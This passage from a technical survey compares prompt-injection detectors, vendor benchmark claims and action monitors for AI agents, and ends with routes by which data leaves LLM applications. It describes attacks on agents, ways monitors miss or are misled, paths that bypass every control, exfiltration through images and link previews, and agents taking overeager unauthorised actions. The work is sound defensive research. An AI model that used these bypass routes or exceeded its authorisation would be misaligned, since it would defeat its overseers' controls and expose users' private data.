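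Limited feedback should slow attackers too. Someone who plants text on a website normally sees neither the detector's score nor the agent's reasoning. The search in *The Attacker Moves Second* had the score, and BrowseSafe-Adapt had a record of the agent's actions. Neither study repeated its detector test without this information, so nobody knows how much of the success depended on it. The *CoER* result, which involved no detector, suggests that losing feedback weakens attackers but doesn't stop them.

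Attackers can also get feedback by rehearsing against a private copy of Prompt Guard or PIGuard, which anyone can download. The finished attack would still have to work on the real application, but the contest emails show that attacks can carry over. The emails succeeded 58% of the time when replayed unchanged against GPT-4o, which wasn't in the contest, and 37% of the time in a coding agent with different instructions. These figures measure transfer between models and applications, not between detectors.

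These tests hardly examine whether operators would notice repeated probing, though it is plausible that they would. LLMail-Inject had no penalty for failed attempts, and BrowseSafe-Adapt reset the application after each one. Jain and colleagues' defenders had no memory of earlier rounds. A defender who could suspend an account after five flagged messages might do much better than any of these results suggest. Suspension would help less against an attacker who rehearses in private or sends each message from a new address.

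*Gandalf the Red* evaluates defences using a threat model that covers multi-step interactions and separates attackers from ordinary users. A tester can therefore measure both the attacks a rule stops and the harm it does to ordinary users. Lakera, the security company that developed it, argues that every such test should also measure the effect on an application's usefulness. A rule that suspends users after several flags would need this check, because a detector that tends to flag harmless prompts could lock out a security analyst before it stopped an attacker.

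## What do vendors and developers report about their own guardrails?

A company looking for a guardrail usually sees the seller's figures first. The seller chose the attacks, the harmless texts and the settings for rival products, and each choice can change the ranking. Outsiders have run a few comparisons, but they disagree on what counts as an attack. The developers of large models instead publish the attack success rate of a whole agent with and without its safeguards.

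### A leaderboard with its owner on top

GuardionAI sells a guardrail called ModernGuard and publishes the *Prompt Security Leaderboard*, which ranks ModernGuard first. The company tested four products, all set to medium or medium-high sensitivity, on attacks from 30 categories. These included single messages, conversations that escalated gradually, and attacks that an automated search revised in response to a model's answers.

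| Guardrail | F1 | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ModernGuard (GuardionAI)** | 86.3% | 88.1% | 84.6% | 16.3% |
| **Prompt Shield (Microsoft Azure)** | 43.0% | 93.5% | 27.9% | 2.4% |
| **Model Armor (Google Cloud)** | 18.7% | 76.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |
| **Bedrock Guardrails (AWS)** | 10.8% | 96.3% | 5.7% | 0.3% |

Judging by the precision figures, the test had about ten attacks for every seven harmless texts. With 1,000 attacks and 700 harmless texts, ModernGuard would miss 154 attacks and raise 114 false alarms, while Bedrock Guardrails would miss 943 and raise two. F1 penalizes misses and false alarms equally, so Bedrock's low FPR barely improves its score. A detector that flagged every text would rank second, with an F1 of 74%.

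The ranking could be very different in real traffic. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, about 2% of Bedrock's flags would be real attacks, compared with 0.5% of ModernGuard's. Bedrock would still miss 94% of attacks, so having fewer false alarms among its flags doesn't make it the better product.

A fair comparison would set every product to the same FPR, which the published figures only partly allow. ModernGuard could match Prompt Shield's 2.4% FPR by discarding 85% of its flags at random, but its recall would fall to 12.5%. Raising the threshold should preserve more recall, but nobody outside the company can tell how much more, so ModernGuard's recall at that FPR could be below or above Prompt Shield's 27.9%. ModernGuard does beat Model Armor on this test, because even random discarding would leave it with a recall of 24% at Model Armor's FPR. These comparisons apply only to attacks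 that GuardionAI selected.

### Gate AI's matched thresholds

In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) tried to fix the problem of unequal settings by using one threshold for all 12,111 texts, which came from 16 public collections. They work for Constellation Network and tested the company's own detector, Gate. At that threshold, Gate caught 95.4% of attacks and flagged about 1% of the harmless texts overall.

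To compare Gate with rivals, its developers adjusted its threshold on each collection until its false positive rate matched the rival's published one, so a more sensitive setting alone can't explain a lead. On deepset, a public collection of 662 prompts, an earlier study had measured a false positive rate of 0.7% for Lakera Guard. At the same rate, Gate had an F1 of 88.7%, against 82.3% for Lakera.

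True matches are rare, however, because few publications report an FPR. Goehausen and Sousa compare Gate with Lakera on seven collections but match them at a published FPR on only two. One is deepset, and the other has an FPR of 29.5%, far more than most operators could accept. Three collections had no published FPR for Lakera, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's FPR to 1% without knowing Lakera's. Gate's largest lead, 30 percentage points, comes from one of these three. The last two collections contain only harmless text, so the FPR is itself the result.

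The rule for choosing the other competitors also favours Gate. Goehausen and Sousa show the first competitor on the list for which matching the false positive rate (FPR) raises Gate's score. If matching would lower Gate's score against every competitor, they omit the comparison.

Matching thresholds doesn't make up for differences in training. Gate's scores come from cross-validation, so it had trained on other texts from the same collections. One of these is NotInject, a set of harmless sentences with trigger words. Gate flagged 2.7% of NotInject, compared with the 12.4% that Li and Liu measured for Lakera, but Gate had trained on most of the other sentences in it. Fomin's tests on left-out datasets suggest how much this can help. Goehausen and Sousa also left out whole collections, and Gate scored far below its average on one built around role-play.

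Gate's developers also admit that they chose the matched thresholds on the same texts they scored, which slightly inflates Gate's results. They copied rivals' scores from older publications without rerunning the products, and they left testing against adaptive attackers for future work. The version of Gate that customers use has had further training on internal data, so its error rates may differ.

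Some developers disclose more than others. For example, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compares a small guardrail with larger ones and reports how much of each test set overlaps with the small guardrail's training data. On a set of Russian injections, the small guardrail's recall was 99.9%, compared with 90.9% and 74.2% for two larger rivals. At least 27.1% of that set overlapped with its training data. On the English injections, its recall was 88%, slightly below the better rival's 90%.

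Developers can also publish results that make their own product look weak. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tests a tool called prompt-shield on three outside benchmarks that its developers had not used to design it. They concluded that pattern matching catches at most 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections. A buyer can learn more from this result than from a near-perfect score on data the developers had used to design the tool.

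### The Palit benchmark

Gate AI took its Lakera figure for deepset from *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (Palit and Woods, 2025). The two University of Edinburgh researchers searched for security tools in August 2024 and found 13, nine of them proprietary. They could test only seven, because most of the proprietary vendors did not take part.

Their benchmark has 500 prompts for four imagined applications: a translator, a financial assistant, a database tool and a general chatbot. Of these, 379 are attacks and 121 are harmless. About 30 of the harmless prompts use the same techniques as the attacks. The researchers ran the tools on the prompts alone, then again with the application's instructions placed in front.

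On the prompts alone, Lakera Guard caught 50.1% of attacks and flagged 5.7% of harmless prompts. With the instructions added and the same vendor settings, it caught about 71% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless prompts. Both false positive rates are rough because the test had only 121 harmless prompts. The 5.7% rate amounts to seven false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 11%.

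The benchmark also shows why accuracy is a poor measure when most of the test prompts are attacks. GPT-3.5, which the researchers used as a simple judge, had the highest accuracy in both runs. With the instructions added, its accuracy was 78.4%, but it flagged 85.9% of the harmless prompts. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 75.8%. Lakera scored only 60.8% on the prompts alone, although it was clearly the more usable detector.

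These results are out of date because the tools have changed since 2024. Rebuff, one of the seven, already seemed abandoned when Palit and Woods tested it. It took 29 seconds per prompt and timed out once they added the applications' instructions.

### Unit 42's test of cloud platforms

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the filters of three large cloud platforms without naming them. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products and so has an interest in finding gaps in built-in filters. Unit 42 finished the tests before March 10, 2025.

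The team set every filter to its strictest level and sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from a public benchmark, and each had already worked on at least one model.

| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| **Platform 1** | 0.1% | 53% |
| **Platform 2** | 0.6% | 91% |
| **Platform 3** | 13.1% | 92% |

Platform 3 stopped two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most of Platform 3's false alarms were mathematics questions, and 25 were requests to review code. On the other two platforms, every false alarm from the input filters was a request to review code. Unit 42 suspects that the filters mistake ordinary code for an exploit.

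Most of the missed jailbreaks used role-play, including 42 of the 51 that Platform 1 missed. Indirect requests, which hint at the harmful goal without naming it, made up most of the rest. Platform 1's counts of 65 blocked and 51 missed cover only 116 of the 123 jailbreaks, so its recall could be as high as 59% if it blocked the other seven.

Unit 42 then switched off the input filters to test the output filters separately. The model, which was the same on all three platforms, refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks by itself. The three platforms' output filters blocked 9, 13 and 8 of the remaining 14 answers. An operator who saw only that at least 117 of the 123 attacks failed on each platform would wrongly attribute the model's refusals to the filters.

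In all these attacks, the user was trying to get forbidden content. The operator of an email assistant can't tell from these results how often the same filters catch an instruction hidden in a message.

### A newer comparison without vendors

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including small detectors and general models used as judges. None of the three researchers works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK AI Security Institute supported the project with a grant. They ran the systems as an operator would, without adjusting them to a common false positive rate.

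The prompt injection test used two public collections with 2,228 prompts, 1,766 of them harmless. PIGuard caught 92.1% of attacks and flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts, while Lakera Guard caught 95.6% and flagged 14.4%. The best general model caught 69.2% of attacks. That comparison is unfair to the general models, because the researchers asked them to look for harmful content, and an injection doesn't have to contain any.

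PIGuard did far worse in Liu's tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents, but *BELLS-O* did not test agents. PIGuard's mostly public training data may also overlap with the two collections. The 92.1% score is good evidence of how PIGuard handles short prompts of familiar kinds, but Liu's results are more relevant to anyone operating an agent.

The jailbreak results depend on how the test defines a harmless prompt. Waibl and colleagues wrapped harmless requests in jailbreak techniques such as role-play or encoding, and labelled them harmless because answering them would do no harm. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of harmless prompts in this part of the test, and PIGuard flagged 58.5%. A vendor could reasonably object that a detector of jailbreak attempts should react to the technique. Many of these flags would be correct for an operator who wants to stop probing, but a chatbot's users would not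 get answers to harmless requests.

The researchers also found that a test can accidentally favour a product. They had generated some harmful prompts with a Mistral model, and in the first run a small Mistral judge scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. After another model paraphrased those prompts, the Mistral judge scored 94%, while the other systems' scores hardly changed.

Independent tests can still contradict each other. *TRACE* (2026) evaluates 18 guardrails that screen for unsafe content and finds that Google's ShieldGemma models block far too much harmless text. In *BELLS-O*, the smallest ShieldGemma model blocked none of 300 harmless prompts and missed 82% of the harmful ones. *BELLS-O* excluded borderline prompts, which explains part of the low false positive rate but not why the model missed so many harmful prompts. The two teams may have interpreted the model's output differently.

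### One product in seven measurements

Lakera Guard appears in more of these comparisons than any other commercial product, so it best shows how much a published error rate can vary.

| Source of the figure | Harmless text | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lakera's advertising** | Internal test, detector tuned per customer | 0.1–0.2% | – |
| **Palit and Woods** | deepset | 0.7% | 70.7% |
| **Palit and Woods** | Own prompts | 5.7% | 50.1% |
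| **Palit and Woods** | Own prompts with application instructions | 14% | 71% |
| **Waibl and colleagues** | Two public injection sets | 14.4% | 95.6% |
| **Waibl and colleagues** | Ordinary requests, test of harmful content | 20.3% | 89.6% |
| **Waibl and colleagues** | Includes requests in jailbreak wrapping | 81.9% | 95.3% |

The advertised rate is secondhand, from Goehausen and Sousa, who compete with Lakera. They point out that no third party measured it and that a new customer would not get it without tuning. It may still be accurate for a tuned installation, where the harmless traffic is known. That can't be confirmed or refuted from the other rows.

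Comparing two products within a row of such a table is reasonable if both were tested on the same texts, although their FPRs will usually differ. Readers can learn almost nothing about the products by comparing Lakera's 0.7% with another product's 5% on different texts. Even two rows for Lakera may describe different versions of its service.

### Attack success with and without safeguards

Model developers test the agent as a whole. Anthropic tested its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, with an automated attacker that tries and combines many techniques known to work. It ran the attacks on the model without safeguards, with an older set of safeguards, and with an improved set.

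| Model | Model alone | Older safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Each rate is the share of roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts that succeeded. The model and type of attacker are the same across a row, so the difference between rates is a fair estimate of what the safeguards add. On Opus 4.5, the older safeguards stopped only about 5% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the improved ones stopped more than 80%.

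Figures from different system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, are not directly comparable. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that, in the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards. That is about four times the 8.0% for Opus 4.5, but a harder test is a more likely explanation than a more vulnerable model, because the same card lists 50.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5.9% for Mythos Preview. With safeguards, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5%.

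The number of attempts affects an attack's chance of success as much as the safeguards do. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. If each attempt on the unprotected graphical agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 would almost always succeed, so some scenarios must be much more resistant than others.

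Anthropic reports that no browser attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if the scenarios were independent, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of about 2%, and a stronger attacker could do better. Opus 4.8 also had no successful attacks in 129 environments with safeguards on and extended reasoning off, so this test can hardly measure further progress. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

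OpenAI reports its results on a different scale. VentureBeat notes that, for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI tested connectors, which link the model to outside services, against known attacks. The card gives a robustness score, where higher is better, so subtracting it from 100% would give a figure that looks like Anthropic's rate but covers only known attacks. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates for direct injection and higher ones for attacks that arrive through tools. That difference is more useful to an operator than a comparison with Claude.

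### Refusals of harmless requests

A low attack success rate doesn't reveal what the safeguards cost, since a browser agent that refused to open any page would score 0%.

The same problem arises with Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models trained on synthetic examples that follow a written set of rules. Waibl and colleagues left them out of *BELLS-O* because Anthropic uses them around its own models and doesn't offer them as a product that others can install. The comparison therefore has no FPR for them, and the 0.0% it lists for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on harmless requests is for the model acting as a judge. To measure the classifiers' effect on ordinary traffic, a tester would have to count the extra refusals they cause, since the model also refuses some requests without them.

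OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. This claim is about the models' own refusals, so an operator can't use it to determine the error rate of a guardrail placed around a model.

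## What can a monitor of an agent's actions detect?

Most of the products compared so far score text, while a monitor of actions examines what the agent is about to do. It can catch an attack whose wording looks harmless, because the resulting tool call doesn't fit what the user asked for.

### Two calls in the email assistant

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the latest emails about a budget. One email, written in a colleague's tone, contains a request to send the draft figures to an outside address. Prompt Guard 2 would probably let it through, since it contains no open attempt to override instructions. If the assistant then calls the tool for sending email, a monitor that compares the call with the user's request could flag it, because the user asked only for a summary.

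Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the budget to the auditor, at the address in her latest email. That email is actually from an attacker, who used the auditor's name and put a different address in the signature. It contains no instruction, so the text filter passes it. The assistant sends the budget to the address in that email, as the user asked, so the action monitor passes the call too. Kim and colleagues call this malicious data injection, because the attacker supplies a false value and no command.

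A stricter monitor could block every address the user hadn't typed, but that would block the auditor's real address too. Allowing only known contacts would stop both harmful calls, and labeling each address with the email it came from might also help.

### Comparing each call with the user's goal

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* documents a check that runs before each tool call and again on the tool's output. A language model receives the proposed action and the user's goal, taken from the conversation. It describes the action and gives its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the action departs from the goal. The check triggers at 0.7 in the sample configuration. It is meant to flag unrelated calls, harmful operations that nobody requested and private data unrelated to the request, but not clumsy steps that still serve the goal.

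OpenAI tested the check on 1,000 synthetic traces, half of which contained a misaligned step. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the check caught 98.6% of the misaligned traces at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. With the smaller GPT-4.1 nano, it caught none at that FPR, despite an AUC of 0.943. The published precision implies that nano caught 80% at an FPR of about 1.5%, so it probably gave its top score to a few harmless traces as well as most of the misaligned ones.

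An FPR of 1% on this test means five false alarms. OpenAI's example of a misaligned trace is an easy one, in which the user wants to schedule a meeting and the agent also looks up bank accounts. An attacker who wants an email assistant to send an email asks for something much closer to the assistant's normal work.

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's open-source guardrails, which include an experimental monitor called AlignmentCheck. The monitor prompts a large model, using a few examples, to compare the agent's whole record of reasoning and tool calls with the user's objective. On Meta's own test of 300 harmless and 300 attacked scenarios in simulated smartphone apps, AlignmentCheck caught over 80% of hijacked runs with a false positive rate below 4%.

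The researchers also ran it over stored AgentDojo runs from ten models, all with the same style of attack. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the share of otherwise successful harmless runs that each set-up flagged.

| Check | Attack success | Tasks completed | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 17.6% | 47.7% | – |
| **Prompt Guard 2** | 7.5% | 47.0% | 1.5% |
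| **AlignmentCheck** | 2.9% | 43.1% | 9.7% |
| **Both** | 1.8% | 42.7% | 10.6% |

AlignmentCheck stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that had worked without it, but it also flagged almost one in ten benign runs, more than twice the rate on Meta's own test. It may have stopped fewer attacks than reported, because Chennabasappa and colleagues counted an attack as prevented if the check flagged the run at any point, possibly after the harmful call.

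### Running the task again without the request

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence for agents that instead compares the agent's calls with and without the user's request. If an injection has taken over the agent, its next call depends on the injected text and hardly on the user's request, so the same call should appear even when the request is missing.

Before the agent carries out a tool call, MELON runs the model a second time. This masked run includes everything the tools have returned so far, but replaces the user's request with a neutral one that asks the model to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it. MELON stores any tool calls from this run. It then converts the agent's real call and each stored call into vectors, and raises an alarm if the real call's similarity to any stored call is above 0.8. For the sending tool, MELON compares only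 the recipient, not the content being sent.

Stored calls matter because the two runs can reach the attacker's task at different times. The real agent may finish the user's task first, while the masked run has no other task and starts on the attacker's at once. Many injections fail to change what the real agent does, so a call in the masked run alone doesn't raise an alarm, and an agent that ignores an injection can carry on. With GPT-4o under four kinds of AgentDojo attack, agents with MELON completed 58.8% of user tasks, compared with 20.8% for agents behind a judge that stopped at any suspicious tool output and 69.1% for undefended agents.

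MELON lowered the average attack success rate in that test from 16.1% to 0.24%. It wrongly flagged nine of the 97 harmless tasks, an FPR of 9.3%. Zhu and colleagues argue that these nine were real risks, because each user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. An operator may still have to count them as errors. People often ask an email assistant to do what a colleague has requested, and MELON would tend to flag the resulting call whether the colleague's email was genuine or forged.

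The word "provable" in the paper's full title refers to a version of the defence that averages the similarity over n different neutral prompts. If harmless calls have an average similarity μ below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most exp(−2n(θ − μ)²), and a matching formula limits the chance of a miss. With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit on false alarms is about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, which doesn't follow from the formula.) The bound assumes that the n results are independent, which is doubtful when one model reads the same text 100 times. It also treats the average similarity for attacks as fixed, although an attacker can try to lower it. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* usually got past the single-prompt version.

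### Reading a shift of task inside the model

An operator who can read a model's activations can check them for a change before the model makes any tool call, as TaskTracker, the Microsoft detector from the LLMail-Inject contest, does. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations at the last token after the model had read the user's request, and again after it had also read the outside text. They trained a linear classifier on the difference between the two. To sharpen the signal, they also asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, though they later found this step might be unnecessary.

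The classifier's training data paired questions with paragraphs from question-answering datasets, and half of the examples had ordinary tasks inserted. None of the inserted tasks was a jailbreak or malicious request, but the test set contained both. The classifier still reached an AUC above 0.99 on six models and beat Prompt Guard and Microsoft's commercial Prompt Shields.

TaskTracker responds to how the model interprets a text, which can differ from how the text looks. It flagged questions when they were phrased as direct instructions, but not when the same questions occurred naturally in a passage. Its signal became much weaker when the prompt included a strong warning that the text contained instructions the model should ignore.

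The harmless paragraphs in this test contained no inserted tasks, whereas real emails contain many requests. On real Enron emails, TaskTracker's false positive rate was about 5%, which would be hard to predict from an AUC of 0.99. Activations can also shift without the agent acting on the injection. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, one similar probe detected failed injections much better than successful ones, so operators should measure a probe on attacks that changed what the agent did.

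### Classifying actions before they run

Coding agents offer the best published evidence on action monitors, because their developers have replaced human approval of each command with classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such classifier for the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow read-only tools and file edits inside the project. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier, a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' outputs or the agent's explanations.

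The classifier has two stages. The first makes a fast yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the same input before deciding.

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First stage only** | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

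An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The 52 overeager actions all came from real sessions at Anthropic. With so few examples, the classifier's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

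If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a monitor with 83% recall and a 0.4% false positive rate would be correct in about 17% of its blocks. A task with 100 checked actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Auto mode makes these false alarms tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which can look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent or hands the decision back to the user.

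*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. A separate agent reviews an action only when it would leave the sandbox, a restricted area where the coding agent can work freely. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the out-of-sandbox actions that users at OpenAI had approved. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads. Across all injection categories, including deletion and tampering, it caught 90.2%, though the researchers considered many of the additional misses too minor to block.

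User approval is a poor test of whether an action is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their approval requests. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment, so they may have been less careful than on their own machines. However, their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, which fits the idea that people stop reading the requests.

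The same announcement gives results for attacks by outsiders. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Part of the improvement came from giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic also commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is almost no evidence about the classifier, because the success rate without it was only 0.09%.

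The commissioned test is more informative about the competitor. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% with Auto-review. The Auto-review setting also restricts the agent to a sandbox, so the reviewer alone doesn't explain the drop. OpenAI has since released a new version.

### Not checked, or checked and missed

When a harmful action gets through, the monitor may have judged it wrongly or may never have received it. A better classifier fixes only the first problem. If u is the share of harmful actions that the monitor never checks, and m is its miss rate on the rest, then

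overall miss rate = u + (1 − u)m

A stress test of auto mode allows this split. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and varied how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions, of which 160 reached the classifier. The published rates imply these counts:

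| | Should have been blocked | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| **Never reached the classifier** | 51 | 42 |
| **Checked and allowed** | 64 | 47 |
| **Checked and blocked** | 27 | 22 |

The overall miss rate was 81%. Of the actions that should have been blocked, 36% never reached the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would have missed them. The actual classifier missed 70% of the rest. The unchecked actions were probably file edits inside the project, which auto mode allows by design because users can undo them through version control. This is reasonable for source code, but a file edit can have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have blocked.

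The 70% miss rate is far above Anthropic's 17%, but the testers deliberately chose ambiguous requests, and another language model assigned most of the labels. The classifier also blocked 32% of the acceptable actions it checked, so ambiguous requests made it both miss more unacceptable actions and block more acceptable ones.

A refusal rate alone doesn't show how many actions the monitor never checked. In OpenAI's illustration of Auto-review, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox without review, and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The refusal rate is about 1% of reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions. An evaluator needs both figures, plus an estimate of how much harm the agent could do inside the sandbox.

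### What guardscope measured

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to find unchecked actions. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection or a job handed to a scheduler. They then worked out which paths a control can check from each of seven positions, and included an eighth set-up with no control.

They tested this analysis by replaying scripted actions without a language model, so every run contained the same actions. Before each run, guardscope sent an action that the control's policy had to refuse and waited for the refusal to appear in the log. Otherwise, a control that was still starting up would have looked like a gap in coverage.

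An unchecked action counted as bypassed if it took effect and as prevented if something outside the policy blocked it. The controls included Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the open-source gateway agentgateway, and ActPlane, which works inside the kernel.

With no other restrictions, the Microsoft gateway checked only calls to remote tools. A network block around the agent prevented both direct connections in the test. Sending local tools through the gateway as well let it control those calls, but file writes and new processes still bypassed it.

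According to the analysis, five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel. They include background processes that keep running after a tool call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the agent. Adding more controls of the same kind wouldn't close these gaps. The evidence is mainly theoretical, because the test actions used only four of the 15 paths, including only one of these five.

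A kernel control is better placed to capture an agent's actions, but it provides less context for interpreting them. It can record a file path or a network address, but not the tool's name or the user's request, so it can't be used to determine whether the user wanted a message sent to that address. Comparing an action with a goal requires a monitor closer to the agent, which more actions can bypass. For an email assistant that can affect the outside world only through a sending tool, the monitor can simply check that tool. But if the assistant can also run code, a script could open a connection without producing a tool call to compare.

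### Judges that read the attacker's text

Language-model monitors differ in how much of an attacker's text reaches them. The two judges in Liu's replay study read tool outputs directly, and AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning, which may repeat an attacker's argument. Anthropic removes both tool outputs and the agent's reasoning from its classifier's input so that text from a web page or the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier was worse at catching overeager actions when its input included them.

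When this text is removed and the user never named a particular job or address, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a tool's output or made it up. Removing the user's messages too gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

Text that the classifier doesn't see can still hijack the agent, which may then propose an action that looks reasonable. Anthropic therefore scans tool outputs separately and warns the agent when they look suspicious. OpenAI gives its reviewer a condensed transcript, according to its developer guide, *Auto-review*. Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers in some cases misled the reviewer into approving a command, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

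### Delay, false answers and many small steps

OpenAI's goal check took a median of about 1.5 seconds with its default model. An agent that made ten tool calls, with a check before and after each, would spend about 30 seconds on checks if they ran one after another. MELON can run its second pass alongside the first, so it adds little delay but roughly doubles the number of model calls. Auto mode avoids most of the reasoning by using the slow stage only on flagged actions, and OpenAI's reviewer avoids more by skipping everything inside the sandbox. Both savings depend on the quick first decision being right.

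Monitors of tool calls can't detect an attack that changes only the agent's answer. If a hostile email makes the assistant report the wrong budget total, there is no suspicious call. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks missed by MELON, which compares the tool calls of two runs, across three models. Of these, 48 achieved their goal through text, for example by recommending an expensive purchase. When MELON compared the full answers as well as the calls, the attack success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.3%, because the wording of the two runs differed even when their calls were the same.

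Harm can also build up over several calls that each look acceptable. An assistant might copy a confidential figure into a calendar entry as a reminder, then later share the calendar with an outside guest. A monitor that judges each call alone is unlikely to stop either one. AlignmentCheck reads the whole record for this reason. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat a chain of commands as one action and to examine a script's contents before the agent runs it.

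Published recall figures rarely show how early a monitor intervenes in such a sequence. Auto-review had a recall of 96.1% on a hard set of agent runs, but OpenAI counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any of its actions. A rejection at the last step may come after the data has left.

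## How does data leave an LLM application, and what can see it go?

An attacker who has taken over an email assistant still has to get the data out. Some checks therefore examine only what leaves the application or where it goes, not how the attack began.

### Three conditions for a leak

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the application can read private data, it reads text that an outsider may have written, and it can communicate externally. An email assistant that can send messages meets all three, because anyone can write to the user. Willison also describes a single tool that meets all three, a connector for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. The connector could read public reports filed by strangers, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

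An application that lacks any one of the conditions can't leak data in this way. Vendors usually remove the third, the way out. An assistant has to read email to be useful, but it doesn't need to load images from unknown servers. Willison lists 17 affected products and features from April 2023 to June 2025, and says vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, mostly by closing the way out.

Data can leak without any text from an attacker, which leaves an injection detector nothing to detect. Engadget's *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* describes apps that users of Grok Build, a coding agent, had shared through links containing four random words. The words were in the part of the address that a computer looks up to find the server, and some services collect such lookups in searchable databases, so strangers could find the links. Claroc, the security firm that discovered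 this, estimated that about 2% of the apps held material that posed a high or critical risk.

### The ways out

When a model's reply includes an image, the chat window fetches it from the address in the reply, and whoever runs the server can read the whole address. If an attack has made the model put private data into the address, the data leaves as soon as the reply appears. A link can carry data in the same way, but the user normally has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a link contained data from the user's inbox in invisible characters. A researcher discovered it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July.

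The security company PromptArmor points out that messaging apps such as Telegram and Slack open links in messages to show a preview, which sends the same request as a click even if the user never clicks. An assistant that is safe in its own chat window may therefore leak data when someone connects it to Slack. Willison (2024) notes in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* that an application posting to Slack can switch the previews off.

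Agents also make web requests themselves, through a browsing tool or code they run. These requests often come from the vendor's servers, as they did in *ShadowLeak*, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the user's browser and the monitoring software on a company's computers may both have failed to record the leak.

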